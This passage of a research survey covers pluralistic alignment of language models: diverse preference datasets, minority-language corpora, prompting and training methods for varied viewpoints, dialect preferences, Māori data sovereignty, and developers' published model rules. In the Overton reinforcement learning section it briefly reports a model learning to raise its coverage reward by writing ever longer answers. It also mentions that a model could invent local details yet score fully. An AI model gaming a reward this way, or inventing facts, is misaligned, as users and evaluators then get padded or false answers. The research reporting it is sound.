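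The paper replies that a single model for everyone also has a narrowing effect. It cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70 per cent. It proposes limiting what a model may adapt to each user. The model could freely adjust its tone, length and level of detail. Contested topics would need safeguards, including user control and a requirement to present other views, while facts and safety information would be the same for everyone. Under these rules, a chatbot could answer the farmer in her own dialect, but it would have to give her and her neighbours the same facts about where the water goes, and describe to each of them the plans they oppose.

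## Trials of broader data, prompting and answers that present several views

A reward model for a group or a single person can preserve a minority preference only if the ratings include it. Some researchers have therefore collected ratings from a wider range of people, on answers that differ more from one another. Instead of changing the ratings, others have changed the prompt, trained models on whole distributions of answers, or built systems that present several views in one answer.

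### Who rates the answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Outside Britain and the United States, Prolific's workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas to keep those regions from dominating. For Britain and the United States, they used samples that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

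Each participant described their background and values, then had about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. Unlike a single choice between two answers, a slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, although two people may use the same slider differently. Every rating links to the rater's anonymised profile, which made possible the reward models for Chile, Mexico and five other countries.

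PRISM's sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English, so it could not have included a farmer in northern Nigeria who speaks only Hausa.

### Answers that differ enough to choose between

More varied raters help only if the answers they compare express different views. Suppose a model produces an argument for flooding the meadows in one of every 100 answers. If a developer draws four answers independently, the chance that at least one contains this argument is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. Otherwise, the farmer has to choose among arguments for other plans, and neither a slider nor her own reward model can record that she would have preferred flooding.

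*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with values far more common than the farmer's opinion. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot. For each request, they chose between an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. After a loss, for example, one person may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another may want secular advice.

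The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People in every country were spread widely along both. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41 per cent of people's scores.

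The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the mismatch. Each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, so somebody who chose at random could easily score far from the middle. The models' scores are averaged over all the requests, so chance affects them less. Sets of four answers that a model wrote independently give a more direct result. At least one answer expressed traditional values in only 15 per cent of sets, and at least one expressed survival values in 30 per cent.

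Zhang, Milli and colleagues address this by having one model write all four answers together, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the two figures from 15 to 60 per cent and from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction doesn't name any values.

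They then tested whether models could learn from such answers. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always preferred one set of values, such as traditional ones, and chose among candidate answers to PRISM's opening messages. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the model fine-tuned on the judge's choices beat its starting version only about half the time. When they were varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned model won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can learn the preference from varied answers, but not that real people would like the results, because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the fine-tuned model.

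The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of human preferences. Its raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For the first message of each conversation, they saw three varied answers and one ordinary one.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
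| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Having ten people judge the same answers lets a developer see how opinion divides on a question, which one label per prompt cannot show. But even when the answers are varied, a majority can still outvote a minority in a single reward model. People in the minority benefit only if developers also use the records of who chose what, or an objective that protects smaller groups.

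### Collecting text in missing scripts

Better ratings can't do much for a language that barely appears in a model's training data. *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) collected text in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian, all minority languages of China. The project came from Peking University rather than from organisations of the languages' speakers. CulturaX, a large multilingual collection, contained 18 gigabytes of Kazakh and 12 of Mongolian in the Cyrillic alphabet, but nothing in the scripts that Kazakhs and Mongolians use in China. *MC²* has a little under one gigabyte of each language in those scripts. The researchers listed suitable websites by hand because automatic language labels were unreliable. They found that 16 per cent of CulturaX's Uyghur text was actually Kazakh or Arabic.

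An easier option would be to convert the plentiful Cyrillic text into the other script with software. The researchers trained one copy of XLM-RoBERTa-large, an older multilingual model, on about 900 megabytes of converted Mongolian and another copy on the same amount of authentic text. The copy trained on authentic text became steadily better at predicting new authentic text, while the other became much worse. The comparison somewhat favours authentic text because the test passages came from the same collection as the authentic training text. The only open conversion tool made many errors, so a better one might narrow the gap.

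Most of *MC²* is news, and some comes from government sites. It may therefore add few of the speakers' own viewpoints, as with the state media pages in web crawls.

### Asking for a country's perspective

A user can also ask for a minority view by naming the people who hold it. This needs no training and often changes the answer, but it can exaggerate a country's views, as it did when Durmus and colleagues named Russia in their prompts.

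Wu and Bodhwani note that a changed answer shows only that the model reacted to the label. To show steerable pluralism, researchers have to compare the answer with what people in that group actually think. National labels can also hide minorities, as with the country-specific reward models, and narrower labels can too. A model asked for a Cumbrian farmer's view might argue for protecting grazing land from flooding, as many farmers would, and miss the view of a farmer who wants to flood her own meadows.

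More detailed labels don't fully solve this, because fewer survey respondents fit each one, leaving researchers less evidence to check the answer against. Describing a person's values may work better. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which short descriptions of people's values predicted their ratings better than demographic details did. This approach requires knowing those values first, which is easier when users want answers suited to themselves than when they want to hear the views of strangers.

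### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a prompt that names no group. It asks a model for five answers and the probability of each. The user or a program can then pick one at random. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 10 per cent.

The method follows from their explanation of why tuned models repeat themselves. They argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, so the reward becomes

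r(y) = r_true(y) + t × ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is its probability under the reference model and t is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the standard objective gives a tuned model whose probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + t/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model recommends the wall three times as often as the meadows, and the two answers are equally good. If t and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the tuned model recommends the wall nine times as often. The meadows' share falls from 25 to 10 per cent, even though no rater has an opinion about floods.

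In HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness score. The researchers measured predictability per token, so their estimates of the bias, about 0.6, can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers. Predictable text may also be easier to follow, in which case part of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

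According to the researchers, asking a model for one joke gets the most typical joke, while asking for several with their probabilities gets something closer to the range in the model's pretraining data. In creative writing tests, asking for probabilities made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and more capable models gained more. When models were asked directly to name American states, they kept producing California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 gave, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a pretraining dataset.

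Listing the answers may matter more than stating their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers to compare the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 78 per cent of the possibilities with Verbalized Sampling and 93 per cent with the plain request. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 89 and 92 per cent. These questions are quite unlike requests for stories, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from Verbalized Sampling in story writing.

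A list of five plans for the town's floods would probably include the meadows. The probabilities beside the plans are less reliable, because they may reflect how often each plan appears in text rather than how many people support it. Asking for unlikely answers can also produce errors, since a mistake can be as unlikely as a minority opinion.

### Training on whole distributions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models to give varied answers in the right proportions without a special prompt. They gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, individuals' ratings, poems and random draws of numbers. Each training example describes a task and then gives several outputs in random order, often all from the same person. They went through the data once, training a base model to predict the outputs.

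The measure of error explains why this preserves minorities. If a share p of people give an answer and the model gives it a probability q, the average penalty is

−[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The penalty is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as people do (q = p). If people split 60/40, a model that matches them has a penalty of 0.67, while one that gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time has a penalty of 1.58. The reward that Ziaei tried had the opposite effect.

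The researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, which they had kept out of training, to compare their models with base models and with the developers' own post-trained versions. The scores are Jensen-Shannon divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ, with 0 meaning they are identical.

| Model family | Base model | Developer's post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
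| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three model families, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model in ten cases, equally well in ten and worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary assistants therefore comes from avoiding the damage that standard post-training does. Spectrum Tuning also made the models easier to use without examples in the prompt, where they put more than 90 per cent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for base models.

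The method doesn't yet produce a good assistant. The models did worse than ordinary assistants on tests of general ability and often ignored instructions about length. The researchers suggest that giving the best single answer and covering all the answers may conflict so much that developers would need a separate model for each.

### Several views in one answer

A model that matched a population's opinions perfectly could still give someone who asks once only one view, so other researchers have aimed for Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. Ordinary post-training may already help a little. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned models' longer answers often combine points that a base model would spread over several answers.

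*Modular Pluralism* (2024) divides the work between models. Its developers trained six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. When a question arrives, each copy writes a comment. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For an Overton answer, it summarises all of them.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user wants and answers on that basis.
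- For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each option once per comment and averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose the farmers are a tenth of the town. If the main model picks the meadows with probability 0.6 given the farmers' comment and 0.05 given everyone else's, the average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

In tests with two main models, the summaries covered 28 and 50 per cent more of a set of listed values than the best alternative. One alternative, telling the model to reflect diverse values, often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" answer and didn't reliably help. The system also predicted the most common survey answer of American social groups more accurately, with ChatGPT's accuracy, for example, rising from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent. The gains were largest for political parties, as expected from models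 trained on political text.

A developer can add a community without retraining the main model if the community has written enough to train a small one. The town's forum might not contain enough text. Answering each question also takes seven models instead of one, and the main model can still leave out a view when it summarises.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, taught a single model to do the whole job. It first lists perspectives and then summarises them for the user. For each training question there is a list of reference perspectives, and the reward depends mostly on

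coverage = reference perspectives matched / all reference perspectives

A program matches each perspective in the answer to at most one reference, so a vague sentence can't count several times. The model also gets a smaller reward for uniqueness, which is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed. If an answer lists four perspectives, two of them nearly the same, and matches three of five references, its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness is 0.75. Without the uniqueness reward, the model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers.

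The middle column of the results shows another program's confidence score for whether the answers expressed the reference perspectives. The last column comes from an adapted version of OvertonBench, a benchmark Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from people's own views, with a language model as the judge.

| System | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
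| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| *Modular Pluralism* with newer models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training clearly helped the small model on both tests. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 on the reference perspectives disappeared on OvertonBench, probably because the first test resembles the small model's training data. Language models wrote those perspectives, though people reviewed the original set. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may favour the values of majority groups. If the farmer's reason for flooding the meadows isn't among them, the model gets no coverage reward for including it.

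### Asking people whether an answer represents them

For the original OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. They also voted on other participants' statements, and a program grouped people by their votes. A model covers a group's viewpoint if the group's members rate its answer at least 4 on average, and its score for a question is the share of viewpoints it covers.

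On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most popular one (held by 61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants and would give the same answer 0.66.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight scored lower than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. An average rating of 4 is a demanding standard, and people who share a viewpoint may disagree about whether an answer represents it.

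The benchmark is weak on rare views because each question had about 60 participants. For a viewpoint with 5 per cent support, the ratings come from about three people. If one American in 100 holds a view, there is a 55 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 60 does.

The score also rewards adding views without accounting for the drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the answer, and that longer answers are harder to read. If an answer gives the farmer one sentence out of twelve, she may not feel represented, and a supporter of the wall may still resent that sentence.

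Human ratings are expensive, so researchers want to use language models as raters instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores from people and scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. When all eight models are ranked by Gemini's published scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks first by Gemini's scores but seventh by people's. Small differences in the automated scores, such as 0.428 against 0.441, therefore mean little.

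Other benchmarks take their viewpoints from existing text. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), one of them, PluralEval, splits online discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which introduced PluralEval, found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals an opinion. A neighbour who mentions he supports the wall may be less likely to hear about the meadows. Automated judges have trouble here too. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. A judge could, for example, count "flooding the meadows would help the birds, but the wall is safer" as support for both plans.

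### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it needs | Kind of pluralism it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Thousands of paid raters, and answers that differ | None directly, but training for any kind can use the ratings |
| *MC²* | Authentic text and people who can check it | None directly, but it helps a model write the language |
| Naming a country or group | Only a prompt | Steerable |
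| Verbalized Sampling | Only a prompt, but longer outputs | Distributional, or Overton if the user reads the whole list |
| Spectrum Tuning | A base model, many sets of human answers and moderate computing | Distributional and steerable |
| *Modular Pluralism* | Text from each community and several models running at once | All three, in separate modes |
| Overton reinforcement learning | Lists of perspectives and moderate computing | Overton |

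Prompting is the only method in the table available to someone who uses a company's model and cannot retrain it or connect it to other models. Developers have more options and can combine them. For example, varied candidate answers could supply the perspectives for Overton training, and people from the groups concerned could check them.

### Can a prompt bring out what the data never held?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that models have learned about varied values but default to some of them. Their results support this for religious tradition and economic security, which people have written an enormous amount about, but provide much less evidence about rare knowledge. In the trial with American states, the model's stated probabilities followed the frequencies in pretraining text, so with the same prompt it would probably give a very low probability to anything rare in that text. The tags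 in *The Culture Funnel* likewise improved a model's use of social norms but not its everyday cultural knowledge.

A model can sometimes produce an argument that was not in its training data. Engineers in many countries have written about letting rivers spread over their flood plains, so a model could probably make a fair case for flooding the meadows even if a filter had removed every post from the town. But it could not infer which field collects water before the river rises. If a user pressed for local detail, the model might invent a field, and it would still get full marks on a benchmark that counts only viewpoints.

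Researchers could find out which kind of knowledge a prompt draws on by training two copies of a model, one of them without any text about some local practice, and trying the same prompts on both, but none of these trials did that.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting the farmer's post into the prompt. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues distinguished this from drawing out information already in the model, and found that ordinary post-training makes models worse at adapting to new examples. Across 76 comparisons on tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35 and more accurate in seven. With the post in its prompt, an assistant can mention the farmer's field, but it may adapt less to her way of reasoning than the base model would.

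## What communities ask for, and which viewpoints should be kept

Most remedies tested so far assume that a group wants a model to learn from its writing and express its views, and often to use its dialect. Not everyone wants these things. Some speakers of African American Language (AAL) prefer a chatbot that answers in mainstream English, and one Māori media organisation refuses to release its recordings openly for anyone to train on.

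### Chatbots that reply in African American Language

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students to judge text-based chatbots. The students had all grown up around AAL and used it often. The researchers took 100 machine-written conversations between a person and a professional, such as a doctor or a teacher. Three language models rewrote the professional's lines in AAL at three strengths, and the students rated every version from 1 to 5 on traits such as warmth and trustworthiness.

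The mainstream version scored best throughout, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and on suiting the role. Scores tended to fall as the amount of AAL rose. The versions with the most AAL contained more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, which Finch and colleagues suspect came across as offensive exaggeration. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but the students said most sounded like a young man. The students may therefore have been rejecting poor imitations of AAL rather than AAL itself.

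The design also made the AAL versions look odd, because the models rewrote only the professional's lines and the students saw a chatbot answer in AAL when the other person had not used it. The study therefore cannot show how people who write in AAL would like a chatbot to reply. The students made at least 1,500 assessments, but the results still depend on the tastes of 12 people at one university, who were reading other people's conversations.

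Eight students then judged spoken versions and preferred an African American voice. They liked that voice best when it read mainstream English. They also rated that voice using a little AAL above a mainstream voice reading mainstream English on warmth, similarity to the listener and how much they would like to use the chatbot.

### Being understood and being imitated

A student who dislikes a chatbot's imitation of AAL may still want it to understand "The creek be rising before the gauge show it". Deas and colleagues cite research in which Black users found that language technology lacked cultural knowledge and suspected that developers had overlooked AAL speakers. Even flawless replies in mainstream English would not resolve those complaints.

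In dialect tests, reward models scored mainstream replies to AAL prompts higher than AAL replies, which reduces the variety of a tuned model's output. The 12 students had a similar preference, so losing AAL replies may not harm every AAL speaker. But misreading a message or rating its writer as less intelligent is harmful whichever variety the reply is in.

A reasonable default would be for a model to understand AAL, draw no conclusions about the writer's character from it, and reply in mainstream English unless the user asks for something else. A model that corrects typing errors should leave the user's dialect unchanged. A novelist who asks for dialogue in AAL should get AAL that a native speaker would recognise, so the training data still needs to include authentic AAL text.

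No general rule will suit every speaker. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers judge texts from the C4 collection. The speakers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on whether it was appropriate for a model to write such a text (0.19). Letting each user choose avoids having to decide which speaker represents the community.

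### The work of adapting to a chatbot

When a model doesn't adapt to its users, they have to do extra work to use it. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about this work. Of the 385 whose answers the researchers could classify, 51.9 per cent reported a cultural or linguistic mismatch, such as a system that misunderstood their accent or assumed Western customs. Even if none of the other 26 had this problem, the share of all 411 would be just under half. People coped by rephrasing their questions, avoiding certain languages or dialects, or adopting a more "standard" tone.

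When a Nigerian user gives up on Pidgin and switches to standard English, they look the same in a developer's records as someone who is satisfied with standard English, which hides the demand for other varieties.

Better language data would solve only part of the problem. In the same survey, 43.1 per cent reported problems such as slow connections, old devices or the price of mobile data, and 33.8 per cent reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers. The survey covered only people who use AI, so it missed anyone these problems had put off altogether. It asked people about their difficulties but did not ask them to choose between remedies, so it is only indirect evidence of what they want most.

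### Consent, ownership and benefit

Some communities want developers to leave their language and knowledge out of training data unless the community agrees to its use. Their first argument is about consent. A grandmother who let a local radio station record her stories did not agree to let a company train a product on her voice, even if the recording is public.

Her consent alone may not be enough either. Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that large technology companies can link data and draw inferences about whole groups. If nine of a family's ten members share their ancestry records, a company can work out a good deal about the tenth. This is one reason Indigenous organisations ask for collective rights as well as individual ones. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them some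 support by recognising a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

Te Hiku Media, a media organisation that belongs collectively to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, describes itself as a guardian of its recordings. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), it explains that guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*, carries duties to the people in the recordings, their ancestors and their descendants. Unlike an owner, a guardian may not sell a recording to whoever pays most.

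The argument from benefit is that Māori speakers could end up paying Google for a service built from their own recordings. According to the article, anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which might include using it to train software that Google then sells.

A critic could reply that training on a recording doesn't take it away from anyone, and that speakers gain when a popular assistant handles their language well. Te Hiku Media argues that most Indigenous people may lack the resources others have to benefit from openly released data and software. Whether speakers gain or lose overall therefore depends on the price and quality of what companies build, and on whether the community has a say in it.

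### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media began as a radio station in 1990 to help revive the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. It built up thousands of hours of recordings, many of native-speaking elders. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so in 2018 it got funding to train computers to process Māori. The project produced an automatic transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice.

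The organisation does not release its data openly. It handles requests for access according to Māori customs, and its licence requires that any benefit from the data flow back to the source. Other developers can apply to connect their programs to its language tools. According to Kukutai, they must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, for building collections of Māori text or speech, for mining Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles.

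The ban on building collections matters most for language models. Without it, a company could run years of Māori broadcasts through the transcription tool and train a model on the output.

The agreement binds only those who sign it, so a crawler can still copy Māori pages from the open web. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Communities can also attach Traditional Knowledge labels to heritage material to set out their conditions for access and use, but these are weaker because nobody can enforce them in court. The Passamaquoddy tribe of north-eastern North America has attached them to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku Media's.

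### Staying out and staying scarce

When a group withholds its recordings, Māori stays scarce in training data, because web crawls contain very little of it. General assistants will then probably remain poor at Māori, which gives speakers another reason to use English. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that speakers of many Indigenous languages can't use voice technology because the large datasets it needs don't exist, and that knowledge a community withholds from outsiders may also fail to reach its own people, which interrupts the passing on of the language.

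Te Hiku Media has responded by building the technology itself. About 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the far north, so the organisation publishes recordings on its own platform, where it controls access. Māori organisations also want data about their own people. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and during the COVID-19 pandemic tribes used neighbourhood vaccination rates to decide where to send help. These organisations want control over data, which is compatible with using a great deal of it.

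But few communities have a radio archive, engineers and public funding, so most would have to negotiate with an outside developer. A community might allow a company to use its recordings for speech recognition but not for a synthetic voice. These uses are harder to separate in a language model, because learning to predict text teaches a model both to interpret a language and to write it. The company would have to suppress the model's ability to write the language in post-training, and the community would have little means of checking whether it had.

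Opting out can also skew the data that remains. If a language's independent writers opt out and the government's news service does not, the news service makes up a larger share of the data. This may have happened with state media in English web crawls.

It is also unclear who may refuse on a group's behalf. The owner of the forum the Cumbrian farmer uses can block crawlers without asking her, even if she wants every model to learn her argument for flooding the meadows. A tribal organisation with elected leaders has a better claim to decide for its members than a website's owner does for its users, but some members may still disagree with its decisions.

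### Two premises about fair treatment

When a group does want models to express its views, a common argument for including them is that treating people fairly requires a model to voice the views they hold. But it is hard to deny that some views people hold are false or demean others, so this argument implies that fairness requires a model to voice falsehoods and insults. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to limit which views fairness requires a model to voice.

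A model can voice a view by asserting it as true, arguing for it on request, or reporting that some people hold it. "Some parents believe that vaccines cause autism" is true, although the belief is false. As a matter of fairness, a group has a much stronger claim to have its views reported accurately than to have a model endorse them. But a report takes up space in an answer and may make a claim seem more respectable than it is, so a developer still needs a rule for which views to include.

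Three questions show how such rules work in practice. The first is whether a school should let Sikh pupils carry a kirpan, the small blade that initiated Sikhs wear as a religious duty. The second is whether vaccines cause autism; large studies have found that they do not. The third is whether the Cumbrian town should meet an invented petition's demand to bar Traveller families from renting homes there.

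| Question | Include every view | Include views within a reasonable range | Separate facts from values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirpans in school | Gives the Sikh case and the objections | Depends on how much support a view needs | Reports any record of injuries, then sets out how people weigh religious duty against a rule for all pupils |
| Vaccines and autism | Presents the claim beside the evidence against it | Leaves the claim out if experts set the range, but may include it if public opinion does | Says the claim is false, and can explain why some parents believe it |
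| Barring Travellers | Presents exclusion as one of the options | Depends on who sets the range | Checks what the petition alleges, but cannot settle whether exclusion is acceptable |

### Including every view

The best reason to include everything is that no person or company can then decide which opinions disappear. Experts have also sometimes been wrong. Most doctors once doubted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but the two later won a Nobel Prize for their work on it. People will also come across the vaccine claim elsewhere, perhaps without the evidence against it.

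But an answer has limited length, so someone always chooses what goes into it. If a model gives equal space to the vaccine claim and the studies that refute it, a worried parent may conclude that scientists are divided. Including the petition does a different kind of harm, because Traveller families use chatbots too. A model that lists their exclusion as one housing policy among several treats their right to live in the town as negotiable.

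*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) argues that a pluralistic system can treat a harmful view as a risk, or as an objection to answer, instead of giving it equal standing with other views. An answer about the town's housing could mention that some residents want to bar Travellers and explain what this would do to the families. That is more informative than leaving the view out, but somebody still has to judge which views are harmful.

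### Keeping to a reasonable range

Teachers and newspaper editors already leave out views they consider unreasonable, and most people accept this because a list of every opinion would be useless. Limiting the range of views also keeps a single answer that presents several of them short enough to read. The range can widen as evidence or public opinion changes.

The usual objection, which Ratto and colleagues raise, is that it is unclear what counts as reasonable, and to whom. A measure of public support can exclude a minority's account of its own religion and include a popular falsehood. Suppose a view needs the support of 5 per cent of the population. A religion followed by 1 per cent would have its practice excluded if few outsiders defended it, while the vaccine claim would be included if 15 per cent of people believed it. The choice of population also matters, since the petition against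 the Travellers might qualify easily if the population is the town but fail if it is the whole country.

Each candidate for setting the range has a weakness:

- Experts can judge the vaccine claim, but they have no special authority over how much a religious duty should count.
- A government could set a range after public debate, but it might also exclude its critics.
- A company can act quickly, but it has an interest in avoiding controversy.
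- The affected group knows its own practices best, but every group could then certify its own views.

If millions of people hear only a certain range of views, views outside it may lose support and become easier to leave out.

### Separating facts from values

The remaining rule is to separate the factual parts of each question from the parts that depend on values. The model gives the evidence on the factual parts and indicates how strong it is, and it presents several positions on the rest. This works well for the vaccine question, because the model can label the claim false and still describe the real disagreement about whether vaccination should be compulsory. The rule also protects small religions, because the number of Sikhs doesn't affect whether their reasons deserve a hearing.

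This rule doesn't fully deal with the petition. The model can check an allegation that Traveller families would increase crime, but the demand to exclude them expresses a value, which evidence alone cannot refute. The rule needs a further principle, such as that an answer should not treat any group's equal rights as optional. That principle is also a value, and the model would not be neutral on it.

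It can also be hard to separate facts from values. Whether a kirpan is "safe" depends partly on injury figures and partly on how much risk a school should accept. A strict test for facts could also exclude knowledge that minorities are best placed to supply. A model limited to official sources would omit the farmer's unchecked observation about the field where water collects first, along with the vaccine claim, which studies contradict. Labelling her observation as local and unconfirmed would keep it without overstating the evidence.

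Separating facts from values seems the best starting point of the three, because it applies different standards to false claims and unpopular ones. It works only if developers add a limit based on people's rights and treat "unconfirmed" differently from "false". They must also enforce that limit carefully, since safety classifiers can flag harmless sentences just for mentioning a minority.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

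Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) calls for a range of viewpoints and distinguishes between facts and values. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on politically sensitive topics, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to try to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". If a user asks, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints.

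This calls for several perspectives on the kirpan, where people disagree morally, and a plain answer on vaccines. Claude may still write a persuasive essay for a view it doesn't hold, because Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. Claude may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and could presumably describe a religious belief in the same way. It should take more care where someone could be harmed, as with alternative medicine.

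The petition is a less certain case. The word "most" allows for some viewpoints that Claude will not argue for, and Claude must use its own judgment to weigh values that include political freedom, the equal treatment of individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups.

Anthropic also wants to avoid "a homogenization of views", because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own opinions could have an outsized effect on society. It wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official bodies disagree, which could give the farmer's observation more weight. But Anthropic admits that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and it aims for judgments that a broad range of the people concerned can be reasonably comfortable with. A small minority could still be uncomfortable with a judgment that meets this standard.

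OpenAI published the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the company has reorganised the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

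Those values support a plain answer about vaccines and a full account of the arguments about kirpans. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a parent asks why vaccines cause autism, because the question falsely assumes that they do.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more specific about disagreement. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists rules from the February 2025 version headed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October 2026 text with its predecessor and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance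 on difficult cases. The petition would be more useful than most of these examples.

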